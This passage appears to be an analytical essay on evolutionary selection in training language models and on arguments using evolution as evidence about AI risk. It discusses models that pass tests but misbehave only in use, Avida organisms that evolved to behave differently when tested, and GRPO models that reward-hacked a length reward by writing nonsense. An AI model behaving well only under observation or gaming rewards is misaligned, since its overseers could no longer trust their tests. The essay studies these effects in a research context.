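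The actual distance was 87.3. After three more tasks, 400 steps in total, the formula gives 173.2 and the actual distance was 173.0. Almost all the movement is what drift alone would produce. The formula is in effect a no-selection control that requires no extra runs.

The model learned even though part of each step was random, because the small useful part keeps pointing in a similar direction while the random part mostly moves the weights in directions that barely affect the loss. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the larger weight changes, a small share of the total, accounted for the gains on the task. A researcher who assumed that every weight change from ES training served the task would therefore be wrong about most of them.

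Drift may also have side effects. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 3.7 percentage points over the four tasks under ES and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports lost abilities and attributes them to large weight changes. Ba and colleagues argue that large changes needn't cause forgetting, and that overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier losses.

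A larger population reduces drift. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues used up to 1,048,576 copies. By Hoy and colleagues' formula, with other settings unchanged, a population of that size would drift about 1/187 as far as one of 30. To make populations this large practical, Sarkar and colleagues build the noise for each table of weights from two much smaller tables. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a formula for the extra sampling error this causes, which is about 0.1% in variance for a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, even with the simplest noise of this kind.

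Sarkar and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of scores, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough.

### Where whole models compete

Even when gradient descent sets all the weights, training can also select among models and keep the survivors. In population-based training, several models train at once, and the program periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, usually with slightly different settings. As in any population, a neutral trait can spread by chance from one model to all the others, unless gradient descent removes it.

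Qiu and colleagues list evolutionary model merging among the uses of evolution with language models. The candidates are recipes for combining existing models. The algorithm scores the merged models and bases new recipes on those that produced the best ones. Most of the methods in the earlier sections apply directly, although a merged model's habits may come from the training of its source models.

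Developers also choose among checkpoints and models from separate training runs. Suppose training gives each candidate a 20% chance of having a certain habit, and the habit raises the candidate's score by one standard deviation. If the developer trains ten candidates and keeps the highest scorer, that model will have the habit about half the time. Gradient descent produced the habit, but selection among finished models made it more than twice as common. If the developer trains the next model from the one it kept, the new model can inherit the habit.

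Developers may also reject models that behave badly in tests. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, 80 always behave well, 15 misbehave both in tests and in use, and 5 misbehave only in use. Rejecting the 15 that fail the tests reduces the share that misbehaves in use from 20% to about 6%. But the share that misbehaves only in use rises from 5% to about 6%, and these are the only misbehaving models left. This process involves selection for passing the tests and, as a result, selection of whatever traits let a model pass.

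Researchers can apply a similar filter when they report results. Qiu and colleagues also trained models to give short answers, and GRPO sometimes produced models that wrote a few meaningless symbols instead of words. They reported this but left those models out of their averages. Someone who saw only the remaining models might conclude that GRPO never has this effect.

To find out what such choices favoured, a researcher needs the rejected models as well as the one that survived, so that they can compare the scores of candidates with and without a particular habit. Examining a single released model, however thoroughly, can't provide that comparison.

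### Existence, necessity and frequency

An evolutionary run can prove that a trait is possible under a stated pressure. Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its ancestor. Copying still became faster, because some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test's inputs. This one run proves that selecting against a behaviour in tests can produce organisms that avoid it only in tests, without any of them having to plan it.

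A run can also refute a claim that something must happen. In Polyworld's control runs, brains became more complex without selection, which counts against the claim that evolution needs selection to make them more complex. But a counterexample refutes only claims broad enough to cover it. Someone who claims that all sufficiently capable AI systems will seek power can reasonably reply that a 60-instruction program isn't capable enough to count.

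Evolutionary runs are also useful for checking methods, because the researcher can know which traits were selected. Feder and colleagues applied a common test to simulated populations that had only drift, and found that it could reject drift 50 times as often as it should. Before using a method on a trained model, researchers could reward a habit in some small models, let it arise without any reward in others, and see whether the method distinguishes the two groups. A method that fails this check is unlikely to work on a larger model, but passing doesn't guarantee that it will.

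Even with an accurate method, we need some idea of how common selected traits are to interpret the results. Suppose a method flags 90% of the traits that training favoured and 5% of the others. If training favoured half of the traits under study, about 95% of the flagged traits will have been favoured. If it favoured only 5% of them, about 49% of the flagged traits will have been. We can't get the share of favoured traits from an evolutionary run in another system.

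An evolutionary run also cannot give the probability that a particular trait will appear in a trained model, because that depends on more than selection. In Stoltzfus's example, mutation bias lets the worse variant win 89% of the time. In a system with an equally strong bias in the other direction, that variant wins only 3% of the time under the same selection. In a trained model, the data and the network's inductive bias (its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well) also affect which traits are easy to reach.

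Even the same starting model and reward don't guarantee the same traits. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment with short answers, the reward depended only on length. Unlike GRPO, ES never produced a model that exploited this reward by writing nonsense in the eight runs of the main comparison. However, a method that produces such a model in 31% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in eight.

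Ba and colleagues found another difference between GRPO and ES when they trained three models on school math problems, using about the same amount of computation for each method. In 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO made the models less likely than before to get at least one right answer, both in 16 tries and in 32. ES raised the average likelihood for both numbers of tries, but GRPO produced larger average gains when a model had only one try. These experiments varied only the search method. Avida also differs from a language model in its variation, data and structure, so frequencies measured in Avida are even less likely to apply to language models.

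### The dispute over evolution as evidence

Some of the best-known arguments about AI risk use natural selection as evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, their main reason for thinking that gradient descent can't give such an AI the right goals is an analogy with human evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people are happy to use contraception. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises their lesson: knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

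Human evolution shows that a process can favour one result for a very long time and still produce a mind that wants something else, so it would be wrong to assume that a trained model must want what its training rewarded. The claim that training will almost certainly fail needs more evidence, because it is about how often such mismatches occur. Human evolution is only one run, and the billions of people who use contraception are not independent cases, because they inherited their desires from common ancestors.

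In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that evolution had far less control than a trainer has. He points out that there was no ice cream when humans evolved, so evolution could not select against a taste for it. People who train AI systems can penalise unwanted behaviour directly. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* makes the related argument that training a model for a task is more like breeding animals than like natural selection.

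Pope identifies a real difference, but trainers can only penalise behaviour they notice during training. A powerful AI system might later face situations as new to it as ice cream was to humans. Neither side can use human evolution to work out how often that happens or how well the training carries over, because these are questions about trained models.

People also disagree about whether human evolution is evidence that AI abilities will jump suddenly. Some argue that evolution slowly built human brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could, and that gradient descent will likewise build something that improves much faster than gradient descent itself. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope rejects the comparison. He argues that human brains improved smoothly, and that human abilities took off when culture removed a bottleneck particular to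 humans by letting each generation keep what the last had learned.

A past case with a well-understood cause can still be evidence, because we can use the cause to judge which other cases are comparable. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* therefore goes too far in objecting that this standard would stop such cases from counting as evidence and so rule out most arguments from past cases. If Pope's explanation is correct, the human jump is evidence about AI systems that have a similar bottleneck and then lose it, and much weaker evidence about others.

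Dan Hendrycks makes a different argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), about competition among AI systems rather than training. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument that the conditions for natural selection apply to AIs and that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build more capable but less understandable AIs would count as selfish in this sense, regardless of its goals.

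The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded in *The Selfish Machine* by comparing AI development to domestication, where people choose what to breed and may prefer obedience. Boudry accepts, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that Darwinian selection can produce selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in nature. Both sides could be right about different circumstances. A market can reward obedience in one product and attention-seeking in another, so knowing that selection is happening isn't enough to tell which traits it favours.

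Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection comes from an open environment. Boudry agrees with them that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), their response, appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about serious harm is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures. This is a reason to act early, but it isn't evidence about which traits selection will favour. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable criteria for when an AI system is evolvable enough to need controls.

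Researchers could already measure some of this selection. Developers who adapt a model with public weights often state which model they started from, so a researcher could count each model's descendants and check whether more obedient models have more of them. This would measure the covariance between trait and number of offspring in Price's equation, with whole models as the parents. Models from famous companies probably have more descendants regardless of their traits, so the researcher would ideally compare models of similar size and ability from the same company. Even then, obedient models might have more descendants because they also have some other trait that developers wanted.
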